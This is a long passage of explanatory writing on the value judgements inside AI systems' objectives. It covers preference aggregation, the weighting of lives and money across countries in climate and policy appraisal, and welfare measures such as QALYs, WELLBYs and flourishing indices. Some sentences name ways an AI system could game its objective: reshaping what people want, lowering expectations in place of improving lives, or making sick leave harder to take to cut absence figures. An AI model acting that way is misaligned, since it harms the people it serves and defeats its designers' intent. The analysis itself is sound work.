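The result can depend heavily on which outcomes the scale covers, as in an example by Pearce that Peitler and Schlag use. One option gives four children 1,001 toys each but lets a fifth child die. The other gives the four 1,000 toys each and saves the fifth. If the scale covers only these two options, every child has a stake of 1, and the first option wins by four to one. If the scale also includes, for each of the other four children, an outcome in which that child dies, an extra toy counts for almost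 nothing.

Peitler and Schlag recommend scaling each person's preferences over the available options for bargaining, and over all possible options for public policy. They warn that a planner who could pick a different set of options for scaling in each decision could justify almost any choice. The list of possible outcomes used for scaling is therefore part of an AI system's objective.

Relative utilitarianism can also reverse standard economic advice. Peitler and Schlag describe a monopolist that would charge students \$20 and adults \$35, or everyone \$30 if the law required a single price. The single price raises consumers' total surplus, the gap between the most they would pay and what they do pay, from \$71,250 to \$82,500. But the students' surplus falls from 25% to about 6% of its maximum, while the adults' rises from 25% to about 33%. If the groups are equally large, relative utilitarianism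 therefore favours separate prices.

### Equalising variance

Scaling from 0 to 1 uses only each person's highest and lowest utilities. Another method divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the average. In the three-option example, Ben's weight becomes about 5.03 and y wins again. Adding q lowers his weight to about 1.07, and q wins outright, with 10.7 against 10 for x.

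This method rests on the judgement that everyone's utilities should vary equally across the listed options. Someone who cares about only one of many options gets more weight than under range scaling, because most of their ratings are identical. The result also depends on how many versions of each option are listed.

AI developers use the same technique to balance reward signals in training. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines several signals and finds that those with large numerical ranges would otherwise outweigh smaller but critical ones. It standardises each signal using a mean and standard deviation measured on a fixed reference set, so the scale stays the same as the model changes. The signals measure aspects of an answer's quality, so equalising them doesn't require deciding what one person is owed compared with another.

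### The Nash product and its fallback

The Nash product multiplies together each person's gain over a fallback outcome, the one that occurs if there is no agreement, so it doesn't require a choice of units. Multiplying Ben's ratings by 100 multiplies every option's product by 100, and the ranking stays the same. If Ann and Ben both rate the fallback 0, the products for x, y and z are 0, 6 and 0, and y wins. Adding q doesn't change this, because Ann gains nothing from q, so its product is 0.

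The result depends on the fallback instead. If Ann's fallback is −10 and Ben's is 0, the products become 0, 16 and 20, and Ben's favourite, z, wins. Ann gets less because she would lose more without an agreement. The rule counts equal percentage gains over the fallback equally, which is fair only if the fallback itself is fair. Engineers can often use a complete loss of service as the fallback, but an AI system that allocates public money may have no comparable starting point.

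Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, raises a different objection to the Nash product. If two people want one indivisible item, the Nash product requires a coin toss and ranks it strictly above giving the item to either person. Under expected utility, a coin toss can't be better than both of its possible results. Peitler proposes relative utilitarianism with the fallback set at 0, which ranks the two allocations and the coin toss equally. Some philosophers and economists conclude instead that fairness requires giving up expected utility for society. Peitler replies that the coin toss appeals to people for other reasons. They may value a public procedure that gives both a chance, or want protection against a biased arbitrator. These reasons disappear if an unbiased arbitrator tosses the coin in secret. Few developers could guarantee that an AI system is unbiased, so the case for a public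 coin toss remains strong in practice.

### Choosing a unit directly

Caradonna and Raines show that Harsanyi's weighted sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash product all add up people's utilities in a common unit, and differ only in which unit they use. In their theory, a unit is a change that everyone welcomes and that the planner treats as an equal gain for each person. For lotteries over money, relative utilitarianism uses a shift of probability from the smallest prize to the largest. The Nash product uses a proportional improvement over the smallest prize, which turns the total into a sum of logarithms.

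A version with Ann and Ben shows why the unit is hard to choose. It starts with a lottery over x, y and z, and moves ten percentage points of probability to y, 5.5 from x and 4.5 from z. This raises Ann's expected utility by 0.05 and Ben's by 0.01. Treating these as equal gains gives Ben a weight of 5 to Ann's 1, and y ranks first. Taking 5.2 points from x and 4.8 from z also benefits both people, but treating those gains as equal gives Ben a weight of 20, and z ranks first. With 5.8 and 4.2, his weight is 1.25 and x ranks first.

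Caradonna and Raines prove that, for a sufficiently varied population with expected-utility preferences, these methods and mixtures of them are the only ones that use a common unit. This rules out many arbitrary formulas, but choosing among the rest still requires a value judgement. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that people who each gain one unit feel the same benefit.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey use the median to avoid comparing the intensity of different people's preferences. They ask how much money a price change is worth to each consumer and judge the change by the middle value. This stops a few very large gains from dominating the result, but it also means that very large losses can have no effect on it. In the toy example, the median child gains a toy.

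### The objection that preferences are the wrong input

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong starting point for a common scale. Someone choosing between two careers may find neither better and still not regard them as equal, so no utility function represents their preferences. People also construct preferences from their values and reasons, so the paper treats preferences as evidence of what matters to people, rather than as what an AI system should maximise. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems, so a system could score well by changing what people want.

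Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that developers may aggregate answers to the wrong question. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers may measure enjoyment accurately, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should reproduce the stories. A fair rule might give copyright holders a veto. They propose many systems, each following standards for its role that the people affected could agree on, instead of one system that maximises humanity's aggregate preferences.

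In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) reply that training on feedback from people who disagree already aggregates preferences, a point Baum and Slavkovik also make. A written constitution moves the problem "one level up", because someone must still choose the principles and resolve conflicts between them.

Developers who decline to choose an aggregation rule can also end up using a poor one by default. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under idealised conditions, the standard training method ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a random alternative. In the example of Ann and Ben, x, y and z have equal Borda scores. If we add a near-copy of y that both of them rank just below y, then y moves ahead. Language models produce paraphrases easily, so the number of near-copies in the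 training data can affect which answers a model learns to favour.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people may not agree on standards, and suggest using the standards they would hypothetically agree on. They expect this to be easier than agreeing on a scale for everyone's preferences, and note that people whose AI systems barely affect others can each use their own standards. This approach works well for personal assistants, but less well for a system that allocates intensive-care beds, where any standard gives one patient's claim priority over another's. One fairness test they discuss, that everyone should benefit relative to a fair starting position, raises the same question as the Nash product's fallback.

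## Weighing people who live in different countries

Since the 1990s, economists have written objective functions for the whole world to work out how far countries should cut their greenhouse gas emissions. Several of these functions give a person in a rich country many times the weight of a person in a poor one, even though none explicitly favours a particular country. This partiality comes from technical steps that an AI developer could easily copy.

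### Putting a price on deaths

Economists often measure a benefit by people's willingness to pay, which is the most money they would give up to get it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, has used this method for deaths. In an example from its 2001 *Working Group III* report, 100,000 people would each pay \$10 to cut their risk of death by one in 100,000. Together they would pay \$1 million for a measure that saves one life on average. Economists call this \$1 million the value of a statistical life, because nobody knows in advance whose life the measure will save.

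People with less money pay less to avoid the same risk, so the value placed on a life is lower in poor countries. According to The Independent, economists in the work behind the IPCC's 1995 report valued a death in Europe or North America at £940,000, one in the former Soviet Union at £180,000 and one in a developing country at £62,500. Converting lives into pounds at these values would make an AI system partial, because it would save one European rather than 15 people in a developing country.

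The economists replied that they were only describing what people pay. Samuel Fankhauser, whose estimates ran from \$1.5 million for an American to \$150,000 for someone in China or Africa, denied ascribing moral worth to anyone, according to *Ten-to-One Against Costing People's Lives for Climate Change*. This is a fair defence of the figures as a description, but it fails once an objective adds them up and maximises the total, because the system then treats them as a measure of how much each death matters.

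The dispute also affected the report's conclusions. The economists estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost only 1.5 to 2% of the world economy, and The Independent pointed out that governments could take this as a reason to do nothing if cutting emissions cost more. According to Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?*, India's delegation called the analysis "absurd and discriminatory". The Global Commons Institute, a campaign group, objected that poor countries had done nothing to cause the problem. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that government delegations meeting in Geneva that summer rejected the summary of the chapter and asked for every life to be given the same value, preferably the higher one.

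The IPCC published the chapter unaltered but amended the summary. According to Times Higher Education, the IPCC acknowledged in the new summary that the authors would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had valued all lives equally. In 2001 the IPCC switched to a single average value of about \$1 million for a life in any country. The US Environmental Protection Agency used the older method in 2023, assuming that the value of a life rises in proportion to national income, which makes one Swiss death count about as much as 20 Bangladeshi deaths.

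If an AI system adopts a common value for deaths and changes nothing else, it can approve schemes that the people paying for them would reject. Suppose people in a poor country would pay \$100,000 per life saved, and the system uses the common value of \$1 million. It would approve a safety scheme that costs \$500,000 per life, but residents who had to pay for the scheme would rather keep the money. To avoid this, the system has to give more weight to everything these residents gain or lose, including cash.

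### Negishi weights

Regional climate-economy models divide the world into regions and find the emission cuts that maximise the sum of everyone's utility over time. Utility rises with consumption, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before, so a dollar adds more utility in a poor region than in a rich one. Without further adjustment, such a model would also move income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal.

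Most modellers did not want this result. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, quotes one team's worry that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Their solution came from the economist Takashi Negishi, who had proved that the outcome of a competitive market also maximises a weighted sum of utilities. The weight for region $i$, with consumption $x_i$ per person, is

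$$w_i = \frac{1}{u'(x_i)}$$

where $u'(x_i)$ is the marginal utility, the extra utility from one more dollar. Modellers first run the model without weights and without any trade or transfers between regions. They then calculate each region's marginal utility in each period, set the weights to the inverse, and run the model again with those weights fixed. One more dollar now adds the same weighted utility everywhere. The weights also produce a single carbon price for all regions, which keeps the total cost of cutting emissions as low as possible in money, as Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, explains.

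Suppose two regions have equal populations. Each person in the North consumes \$40,000 a year and each person in the South \$4,000, and utility is the natural logarithm of consumption. Marginal utility at consumption $x$ is then $1/x$, so each person's Negishi weight equals their consumption in thousands of dollars, which is 40 in the North and 4 in the South. The table compares a climate policy with a cash transfer, in amounts per person.

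| | Policy: North loses \$1,000, South gains \$500 | Transfer: \$1,000 from North to South |
|---|---|---|
| Change in total money | −\$500 | 0 |
| Change in score, equal weights | **+0.09** | **+0.20** |
| Change in score, Negishi weights | −0.54 | −0.12 |

With equal weights, both increase total welfare in the model, because \$500 is an eighth of a southerner's consumption and \$1,000 is a fortieth of a northerner's. With Negishi weights, both reduce it. When total consumption is fixed, a weighted sum of logarithms is highest if consumption is divided in the same proportions as the weights, and the modellers have copied the weights from the existing division. The existing division therefore always scores highest, and it would still do so under recalculated Negishi weights if southerners had \$400 each instead of \$4,000.

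Stanton objects that the modellers are selective in applying the principle that a dollar means less to the rich. They apply it when they compare today's people with a wealthier future generation, which lowers the value of preventing future damage, but suppress it when they compare rich and poor people alive at the same time.

One defence of the weights is that they only help to simulate a market, and that the maximisation is "purely algorithmic", a phrase Lang quotes. This is reasonable for a forecasting tool, but an AI system would act on the result of the maximisation, which would turn the simulation into a policy. Another defence is that governments can address inequality separately, through transfers. Lang replies that the efficient amount of emission cuts depends on how wealth is distributed, and that transfers on the required scale may be politically impossible.

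Designers who want to leave global inequality alone still have to choose which weights to use. *Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Kotchen and Gordon, 2026) shows that the choice depends on whether countries have a right to pollute or a right to be free of pollution. Negishi weights implicitly assume a mixture of the two. Under a full right to be free of pollution, polluters would owe money to the countries they damage, and the weights would be different.

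Switching from Negishi weights to equal weights has a noticeable but not enormous effect on climate policy. Lang compared the two in RICE, a widely used regional model, ruling out transfers in both cases. With one carbon price for the world, equal weights raised the 2025 price by about 15%. When rich regions could have higher prices than poor ones, total emissions under equal weights were 21% lower than with Negishi weights. Most of the rise in the single price comes from Africa, which suffers the most damage from warming and would prefer a price more than twice as high as the Negishi one. Equal weights raise the single price only if poorer regions prefer a higher price than richer ones. Poorer regions may not prefer one if warming does them little damage, or if a higher price would make them cut emissions much more and so bear more of the cost.

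### Equity weights in official guidance

Equity weights adjust amounts of money for the income of the people who gain or lose them. If $y_i$ is the income of group $i$ and $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference income, each dollar counts

$$w_i = \left(\frac{y_i}{y_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how quickly the value of a dollar falls as income rises, and plays the same role as inequality aversion in the concave sum. At $\varepsilon = 0$ all dollars count equally, much as they do under Negishi weights. At $\varepsilon = 1$, with the North as the reference, a southerner's dollar counts ten times as much as a northerner's, so the climate policy scores −1,000 + 5,000 = +4,000.

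If willingness to pay is proportional to income, these weights count lives equally only when $\varepsilon = 1$. A death in the South starts with a tenth of the value of a death in the North, and $\varepsilon = 1$ makes the two values equal. The IPCC made the same point about its common value in 2001. At $\varepsilon = 1.4$, a dollar in the South counts about 25 times as much as a dollar in the North, so a death in the South counts about 2.5 times as much as one in the North. A developer who wants lives to count equally and money to count according to need has to check that the two aims are consistent.

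Germany's environment agency has recommended equity weights since 2007. *Handbook on Environmental Value Factors* (Eser, Matthey and Bünger, 2025) explains that €1 of damage is 1/500 of the average income in a country where that average is €500, but 1/5,000 where it is €5,000, so the agency gives the first ten times the weight. The agency values the damage from German emissions as if everyone in the world had Germany's average income. It puts the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 at €990 if future people's welfare counts as much as ours, and at €345 if it counts 1% less for each year of delay.

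The agency uses national averages, so it treats a wealthy landowner in a poor country as poor. Two people with the same income can have different weights because of where they live, which violates anonymity between persons. An AI system with data on individual incomes could avoid this.

The United States has reversed its position. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal regulation, allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income. Viscusi (2024), *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, sets out the formula, which uses the US median income as the reference and $\varepsilon = 1.4$. A dollar for someone with half the median income therefore counts about 2.6 times as much as a dollar at the median. The guidance also let agencies count effects outside the country in some cases, as GW Regulatory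 Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* notes. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, by one of the expert reviewers, reports that most of them thought the changes to distribution and scope were ill-advised. In January 2025 an executive order, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), instructed the budget office to revoke the guidance and restore the 2003 version. That April, the office's director revoked a companion document in Vought (2025), *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*.

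The British government is moving towards income weights, but only within its borders. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), its guide to judging public spending, defines a proposal's social value as its value to UK residents. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes the new edition's stronger encouragement to use distributional weights where relevant. For discounting future benefits, the Treasury sets $\varepsilon$ at 1.0, although HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of up to 1.5. An AI system that maximised social value as the Treasury defines it could give more weight to a pound received by a poor UK resident than to one received by a rich resident, and no weight to a pound received by someone living in Bangladesh.

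### Persons, compatriots and states

Cosmopolitans hold that a person's country makes no difference to how much their good counts. A simple way to test an objective is to swap two people's nationalities, keep their welfare the same, and see whether the score changes. The equal-weighted sum of utilities passes this test. Negishi weights fail it in the example, because a northerner's utility counts ten times as much as a southerner's. A sum of money passes if the test also holds income fixed, but it doesn't account for the different amounts of good that the same money can do. The cosmopolitan condition therefore has to apply to welfare rather than money.

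Other philosophers defend special duties to compatriots. An objective can include these duties by multiplying the utility of the operator's own citizens by some number $k$. With logarithmic utility and equal populations, a northern system that could transfer money freely would stop when northerners had $k$ times as much as southerners. If $k$ is 2, it would still take about \$10,700 a year from each northerner. $k$ would have to be 10 to justify the present distribution. Effects on work and investment would reduce the ideal transfer, but a moderate preference for compatriots doesn't support the zero weight that national guidance often gives to foreigners.

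Many defenders of special duties would reject the multiplier. Thomas Nagel, for example, argues that citizens owe one another a fair distribution because they jointly impose laws and taxes on one another, but owe outsiders only basic humanitarian help and respect for their rights. An objective can express this view as a limit, under which the system works for its own country's citizens but must not harm outsiders and must help them in an emergency. Germany's carbon values are compatible with this approach, because they include the damage that German emissions do abroad without implying that Germany must share its income. Harm is difficult to define, however. If a ministry's AI system buys up scarce vaccine and people abroad go without, the designers must decide whether it has harmed them or merely failed to help.

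Robert Goodin has a more cosmopolitan explanation, in which special duties to compatriots are a division of labour. Everyone's welfare matters equally, but states can protect people best if each looks after its own, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. This would allow a national AI system to serve only its own residents, provided that the systems together cover everybody. People whose government has no such system, or has one that is hostile to them, would be a shared responsibility.

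A national objective may also include foreigners because citizens care about them. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, points out that individuals can have their own views on whose interests should count. If an AI system adds up citizens' preferences and those preferences include concern for people abroad, foreigners get some weight, but how much depends on how generous the citizens are.

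The third position gives states equal standing. John Rawls imagined representatives of different peoples choosing principles for international relations without knowing the size or strength of their own. He concluded that peoples are equal parties to agreements and that better-off ones must help societies that lack the means to run decent institutions, but he did not call for redistributing wealth without end. On this reading, equal standing gives each state an equal say in choosing an AI system's objective, but doesn't require the objective to count national averages equally, as in the example of the countries with 90 and ten people. If a global fund paid every state the same amount, Tuvalu would receive more than 100,000 times as much per resident as India, and nothing would guarantee that governments passed the money on.

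### Sharing the gains from advanced AI

These disagreements would matter more if one country gained most of the benefits of a much more capable AI system. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider machines that far exceed human abilities and could multiply the size of the economy. They ask how such machines should change the views people already hold, without defending one theory of justice. They give three reasons for sharing the benefits more widely. These reasons apply more directly to individuals than to states.

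They argue that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger if such a system went wrong, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits if it goes well. They suggest that people who face a risk from someone else's project should be compensated for the risk itself, since nobody can compensate them after a catastrophe. This principle revives the 1995 argument. At Fankhauser's values, a one-in-a-thousand risk of death would entitle an American to \$1,500 and someone in China to \$150. The compensation is impartial only if it uses the same value of life for everyone.

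They next argue that nobody knows who will develop the technology first. Since extra wealth matters less to those who already have plenty, most parties should want to insure themselves by agreeing in advance to share the winnings. Bostrom and colleagues reason about power in the same way, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. For wealth, suppose two states with logarithmic utility are in a race that will leave the winner with 100 units and the loser with 1. If their chances are even, each would accept a guaranteed 10 units instead of the gamble, so both would gladly agree to 50.5 each. If one state has a 90% chance of winning, it will refuse anything below about 63, while its rival will accept less than 2. The insurance argument therefore supports some sharing, but on terms that favour the likely winner,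 and it weakens as the leader becomes easier to identify.

Their last argument is that a very rich state can be generous at little cost. If the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of world output could pay everyone \$40,000 a year. A sufficiently rich state could give the whole world an excellent standard of living for 0.1% of its output, and whether it gave anything would then matter far more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. Similarly, whether an objective gives foreigners any weight can matter far more than how much. Suppose an AI system gives foreigners a thousandth of the weight of citizens, and that the two groups are equally large and the foreigners have no other income. With logarithmic utility, it would give the foreigners about 0.1% of output, which comes to \$40,000 each once output reaches about \$40 million per citizen. If their weight were zero, they would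 get nothing at any level of output.

This argument works for food, housing and medicine, where people's needs can largely be met. It is less convincing for rivalry between governments. A country's military strength matters relative to that of other countries, so a state that cares about its rank may see a reason to withhold even 0.1% if the money would help a rival catch up.

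## Measuring welfare and the value judgements in each measure

An objective that gives everyone the same weight can still favour one view of the good life, depending on what it measures about each person. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) sorts philosophers' accounts of well-being into four families. Hedonic theories identify well-being with happiness, and conative theories identify it with getting what one wants. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Perfectionist theories hold that people flourish by developing virtues and using their abilities well. Every common measure of welfare fits some of these theories better than others.

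### Income and satisfied preferences

Income is the easiest measure to collect. Economists often prefer consumption, the market value of the goods and services someone uses in a year, because people can save or borrow rather than spend exactly their income. A broad version also puts a price on state schooling, home cooking and care from relatives. Most data leave out unpaid cooking and care, so if a parent gives up a job to look after a child, the figures show only a loss.

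Surveys usually record a household's income, which researchers have to convert into a figure for each person. *Quality adjusted life years based on health and consumption* (Cookson, Skarda and colleagues, 2020) uses an American formula that divides household income by (adults + 0.5 × children)<sup>0.7</sup>. A couple with two children and \$60,000 therefore count as four people with about \$27,800 each. The half weight for children and the exponent, which allows for the savings from sharing a home, are already judgements about need.

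Measuring welfare by income fits the view that society should give people resources and let them decide how to use them. But by this measure, two people with the same income are equally well off even if one of them spends half of it on medical care.

A measure of welfare based on satisfied preferences can cover health, family and anything else people care about, including other people's lives. Manski notes that economists usually count only preferences about one's own life. The economist Marc Fleurbaey explains that otherwise a person's share would depend on how much goodwill or malice others feel towards them. Suppose housing a refugee family gives them 10 units of utility, and 20 neighbours who dislike refugees lose one unit each. If every preference counts, an AI system that maximises the sum leaves the family homeless. Excluding preferences about others avoids this, but it also excludes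 any concern the neighbours have for the family. Manski would rather include the views people hold about fairness, and accepts that some want more inequality.

People also want things that don't make their lives better. Laukkonen and colleagues give the example of chatbot users who prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. Some economists propose "laundering" preferences, or using the ones people would have if they were well informed and consistent. Someone then has to decide which preferences are mistakes, and the more they correct, the closer the measure comes to an objective list.

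### Healthy years

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a score for health. Full health scores 1 and a state as bad as being dead scores 0. Researchers get the scores by asking people to make trade-offs. Someone who is indifferent between ten years with a condition and seven in full health gives the condition a score of 0.7.

The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, counts losses of health instead. It adds the years lost to early death to the years lived with a condition, after multiplying the latter by a weight for the condition's severity. Both measures treat health as a good that everyone needs, whatever else they want. They leave out poverty, loneliness and other harms except where these affect health.

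The first DALYs, which Christopher Murray and colleagues developed in the early 1990s, also weighted years by age. A year lived at age $x$ counted

$$0.1658\,x\,e^{-0.04x}$$

so a year at 25 counted about 1.5, and a year at 5 or at 70 about 0.7. The argument was that children and old people depend on adults in the middle of life. Defenders added that everyone passes through every age, so the weights treat whole lives equally. This reply fails for children who die before reaching the ages that count most. The early DALYs also discounted future years by 3% a year, which reduced the 80 years lost when a newborn died to about 30. The Global Burden of Disease study dropped both adjustments in its 2010 edition.

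The disability objection applies to QALYs even without these adjustments. Suppose a year of life with a disability scores 0.7. Ten more years are then worth 7 QALYs for someone who has the disability and 10 for someone who doesn't, so an AI system allocating scarce doses by QALYs would save the second person first. In 1992 the US government rejected Oregon's plan for rationing public health care, partly because the plan relied on surveys that rated life with a disability as worse.

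If designers score life with the disability at 1 instead, the two patients count equally, but a cure for the disability scores zero. Some health economists try to avoid both results by counting all added years equally and using the lower score only to value improvements in years the patient would have lived anyway. Under this method, a treatment that adds ten years and cures the disability during those years scores no higher than one that only adds the years.

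Cookson and colleagues extend the QALY to living standards. Their score for a year of life is

$$w = h + u(c) - 1$$

where $h$ is the health score and $u(c)$ is the value of consumption $c$. The function $u$ rises steeply at first and then flattens. Designers fix it by choosing three numbers: a minimal consumption that makes a healthy life as bad as being dead ($u = 0$), a good standard of living ($u = 1$), and the speed at which extra money loses value. With \$300, \$30,000 and 1.26, moving someone from \$600 to \$30,000 a year adds 0.76 of a good year, and moving someone from \$30,000 to \$100,000 adds 0.11. In money, the second gain is more than twice as large as the first.

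The formula counts an improvement in health equally for rich and poor, which avoids the main fault of willingness to pay, but it still gives less weight to preventing a poor person's death. A healthy year on \$600 scores only 0.24, so extending a very poor person's life by a year counts about a quarter as much as extending a prosperous person's. This parallels the disability objection, and it applies to any measure that values extra years by how good they are, unless the designers add a rule that all lives count equally.

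### Life satisfaction

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. *WELLBY* (Frijters and Krekel, 2025) describes it as a measure of the quality and length of life, as judged by individuals. Someone whose life satisfaction rises from 6 to 7 for five years gains five WELLBYs. Designers don't need to weigh health against friendship, because people do this themselves when they rate their lives. The measure suits hedonic theories and the view that people are the best judges of their own lives.

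The WELLBY (one point of life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale for one person for one year) needs a zero point before it can value a longer life. An extra year at 6 adds six WELLBYs if being dead counts as 0, but only four if being dead counts as 2. If an AI system that maximises WELLBYs can either give one person ten more years at 6 or raise 50 people by one point for a year, it extends the one life under the first assumption (60 against 50) but helps the 50 people under the second (40 against 50).

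The best-known objection to measuring welfare by satisfaction is that people adapt to hardship. Many people with disabilities report higher satisfaction than others expect. They may have learned to live well, in which case surveys of the general public overstate how bad disability is. Or they may have lowered their expectations, so their answers don't reflect a real loss. The economist Amartya Sen stressed the second possibility, arguing that people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to want little. An AI system that maximised satisfaction would then have less reason to help them. It might also find it easier to lower people's expectations than to improve their lives.

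People in different cultures may also use the scale differently. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries. Average answers to ten questions about satisfaction, health, meaning, character and relationships ranged from 5.93 in Japan to 8.47 in Indonesia, with Kenya at 7.77. If these figures are comparable, an objective that gives priority to the worst off should help Japan before Kenya. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against taking the ranking literally, because people may interpret the questions and the scale differently. A Japanese habit of choosing middling numbers can't fully explain the pattern, though, because it also appears when answers are reduced to two categories.

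A developer could rescale each country's answers to the same average, but would have to assume that all countries are equally satisfied. The developer could instead follow the same people over time, as *Cohort update* (2026) describes for the survey's second and third rounds. This removes any lasting difference in how people use the scale, but the developer must still assume that a one-point rise means the same in Tokyo and Jakarta.

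The choice of survey question also affects what is measured. Many international surveys use Cantril's ladder, on which people rate their life between the worst and the best possible for them. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder* (2026) reports that answers to a plain life satisfaction question correlate more strongly with the other parts of well-being than ladder ratings do.

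### Three programmes with equal budgets

Suppose three programmes cost £10 million each. After running costs, the first gives £9 million in cash to poorer households. The second adds 140 years of healthy life. The third, a counselling service, raises 800 people's life satisfaction by one point for a year. Assume they have no other effects.

Britain has official monetary values for comparing QALYs and WELLBYs. The government values a QALY at £70,000, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025). The Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, according to HACT's *measuring life satisfaction*.

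| | Cash | Healthy years | Counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official central values | £9.0m | £9.8m | **£10.4m** |
| Lower official value for satisfaction | £9.0m | **£9.8m** | £8.0m |
| Central values, each pound of cash counting double | **£18.0m** | £9.8m | £10.4m |

A different option ranks first in each row. The first two rows differ only in which value of a WELLBY they take from the Treasury's range. Counselling ranks above healthy years whenever a QALY is worth less than 5.7 WELLBYs (800 divided by 140). Before any adjustment for price changes, the official figures imply that a QALY is worth 5.4 WELLBYs at the central value, 7 at the lower value and 4.4 at the upper value. The third row uses the equity weights from climate policy, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and recipients on half the reference income.

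The range is wide because *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* bases the lower end on the Treasury's value for a QALY and the upper end on estimates of what people would pay for more satisfaction. It also recommends a linear conversion, so a rise from 2 to 3 is worth the same as a rise from 8 to 9.

The value of a QALY is just as open to judgement. *The value of health and well-being from a societal perspective* describes a Dutch threshold that ranges from €20,000 for mild diseases to €80,000 for severe ones, to reflect public ideas of solidarity. If Britain did the same and the 140 healthy years came from treating a mild disease, the health programme could be worth a quarter as much and come last in every row. Estimates from an earlier Dutch survey ranged from €26,200 to €81,500 per QALY, depending on how the researchers treated people's attitudes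 to probability and whether respondents might benefit themselves.

More data would narrow some of these ranges. Surveys can show what people would pay for health, or how satisfaction changes with income, but not how much satisfaction should count when people would rather have the money, or whether sick people have a stronger claim than unhappy people. Cookson and colleagues accept that their three numbers have to be set by public decision makers after a debate. Measuring all three programmes in life satisfaction would remove the exchange rates, but it would give no weight to anything else. If the patients had adapted to their illness, the 140 healthy years would count for very little.

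### Flourishing indices

A flourishing index combines measures of several parts of a person's life. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, developed the best-known one. People answer two questions, each on a scale from 0 to 10, about each of six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. The index is the average of their answers. VanderWeele chose the first five domains because almost everyone wants them for their own sake, and added financial security because it helps people keep the others.

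The character questions ask whether people always act to promote good and whether they can give up happiness now for more later. These questions make the index less like a measure of life satisfaction and more perfectionist, since a contented but selfish person should score lower, though people rate their own virtue. The index leaves out politics and community life, on which VanderWeele and colleagues expect less agreement between cultures.

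An objective built on these domains could still favour one side in disputes about religion and the family. Averaged across the 22 countries, people who attend religious services more than once a week score 7.67, and those who never attend score 6.86. Married people score 7.34 and divorced people 6.85. VanderWeele and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, but they think other research suggests that marriage and worship help people to flourish. An AI system that maximised the index and treated that view as correct would have a reason to promote marriage and worship.

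### Flourishing as an AI system's objective

*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes building flourishing into the objectives of AI systems. It uses six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Character no longer has its own dimension. The spiritual dimension covers meaning, hope and connection to something larger than oneself, with or without religion. The planetary dimension covers the capacity of ecosystems to sustain human and non-human life.

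Surveys are too slow for companies that want to track the effects of AI as they introduce it, so Ruan and colleagues add indicators such as sickness absence and use of support services. They warn that some of these are ambiguous, because greater use of mental-health services can mean more distress or better access. A system rewarded for low sickness absence could improve its score by making it harder to call in sick.

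Total flourishing is a weighted sum over people:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_i F_i$$

Here $F_i$ is person $i$'s flourishing and $\omega_i$ is a weight that can favour the worse off. Ruan and colleagues then give an "expanded form", in which $F$ is a weighted sum of the six dimensions and the six weights add up to 1. They use the same symbol for both sets of weights, but the two sets answer different questions. One determines how much priority a poor person gets over a rich one, and the other how much health counts against friendship. A complete objective needs both:

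$$F = \sum_i \omega_i \sum_{j=1}^{6} \lambda_j D_{ij}$$

where $D_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score on dimension $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the weight of that dimension. Planetary well-being fits this form badly. Everyone shares the same climate, and the formula doesn't show whether a forest counts for its own sake or only for what it does for people.

The AI system's reward combines flourishing with a conventional goal:

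$$R = \alpha\Pi + \beta F$$

$\Pi$ stands for profit, engagement, efficiency or output. Ruan and colleagues expect $\beta$ to approach 1 as advanced AI makes goods abundant, so that flourishing becomes the main goal. But $\beta$ means little without $\alpha$ and the units of $F$ and $\Pi$. If $F$ runs from 0 to 100, $\Pi$ is profit in dollars and $\alpha$ is 0.01, then \$10,000 of profit counts as much as the whole range of human flourishing even when $\beta$ is 1.

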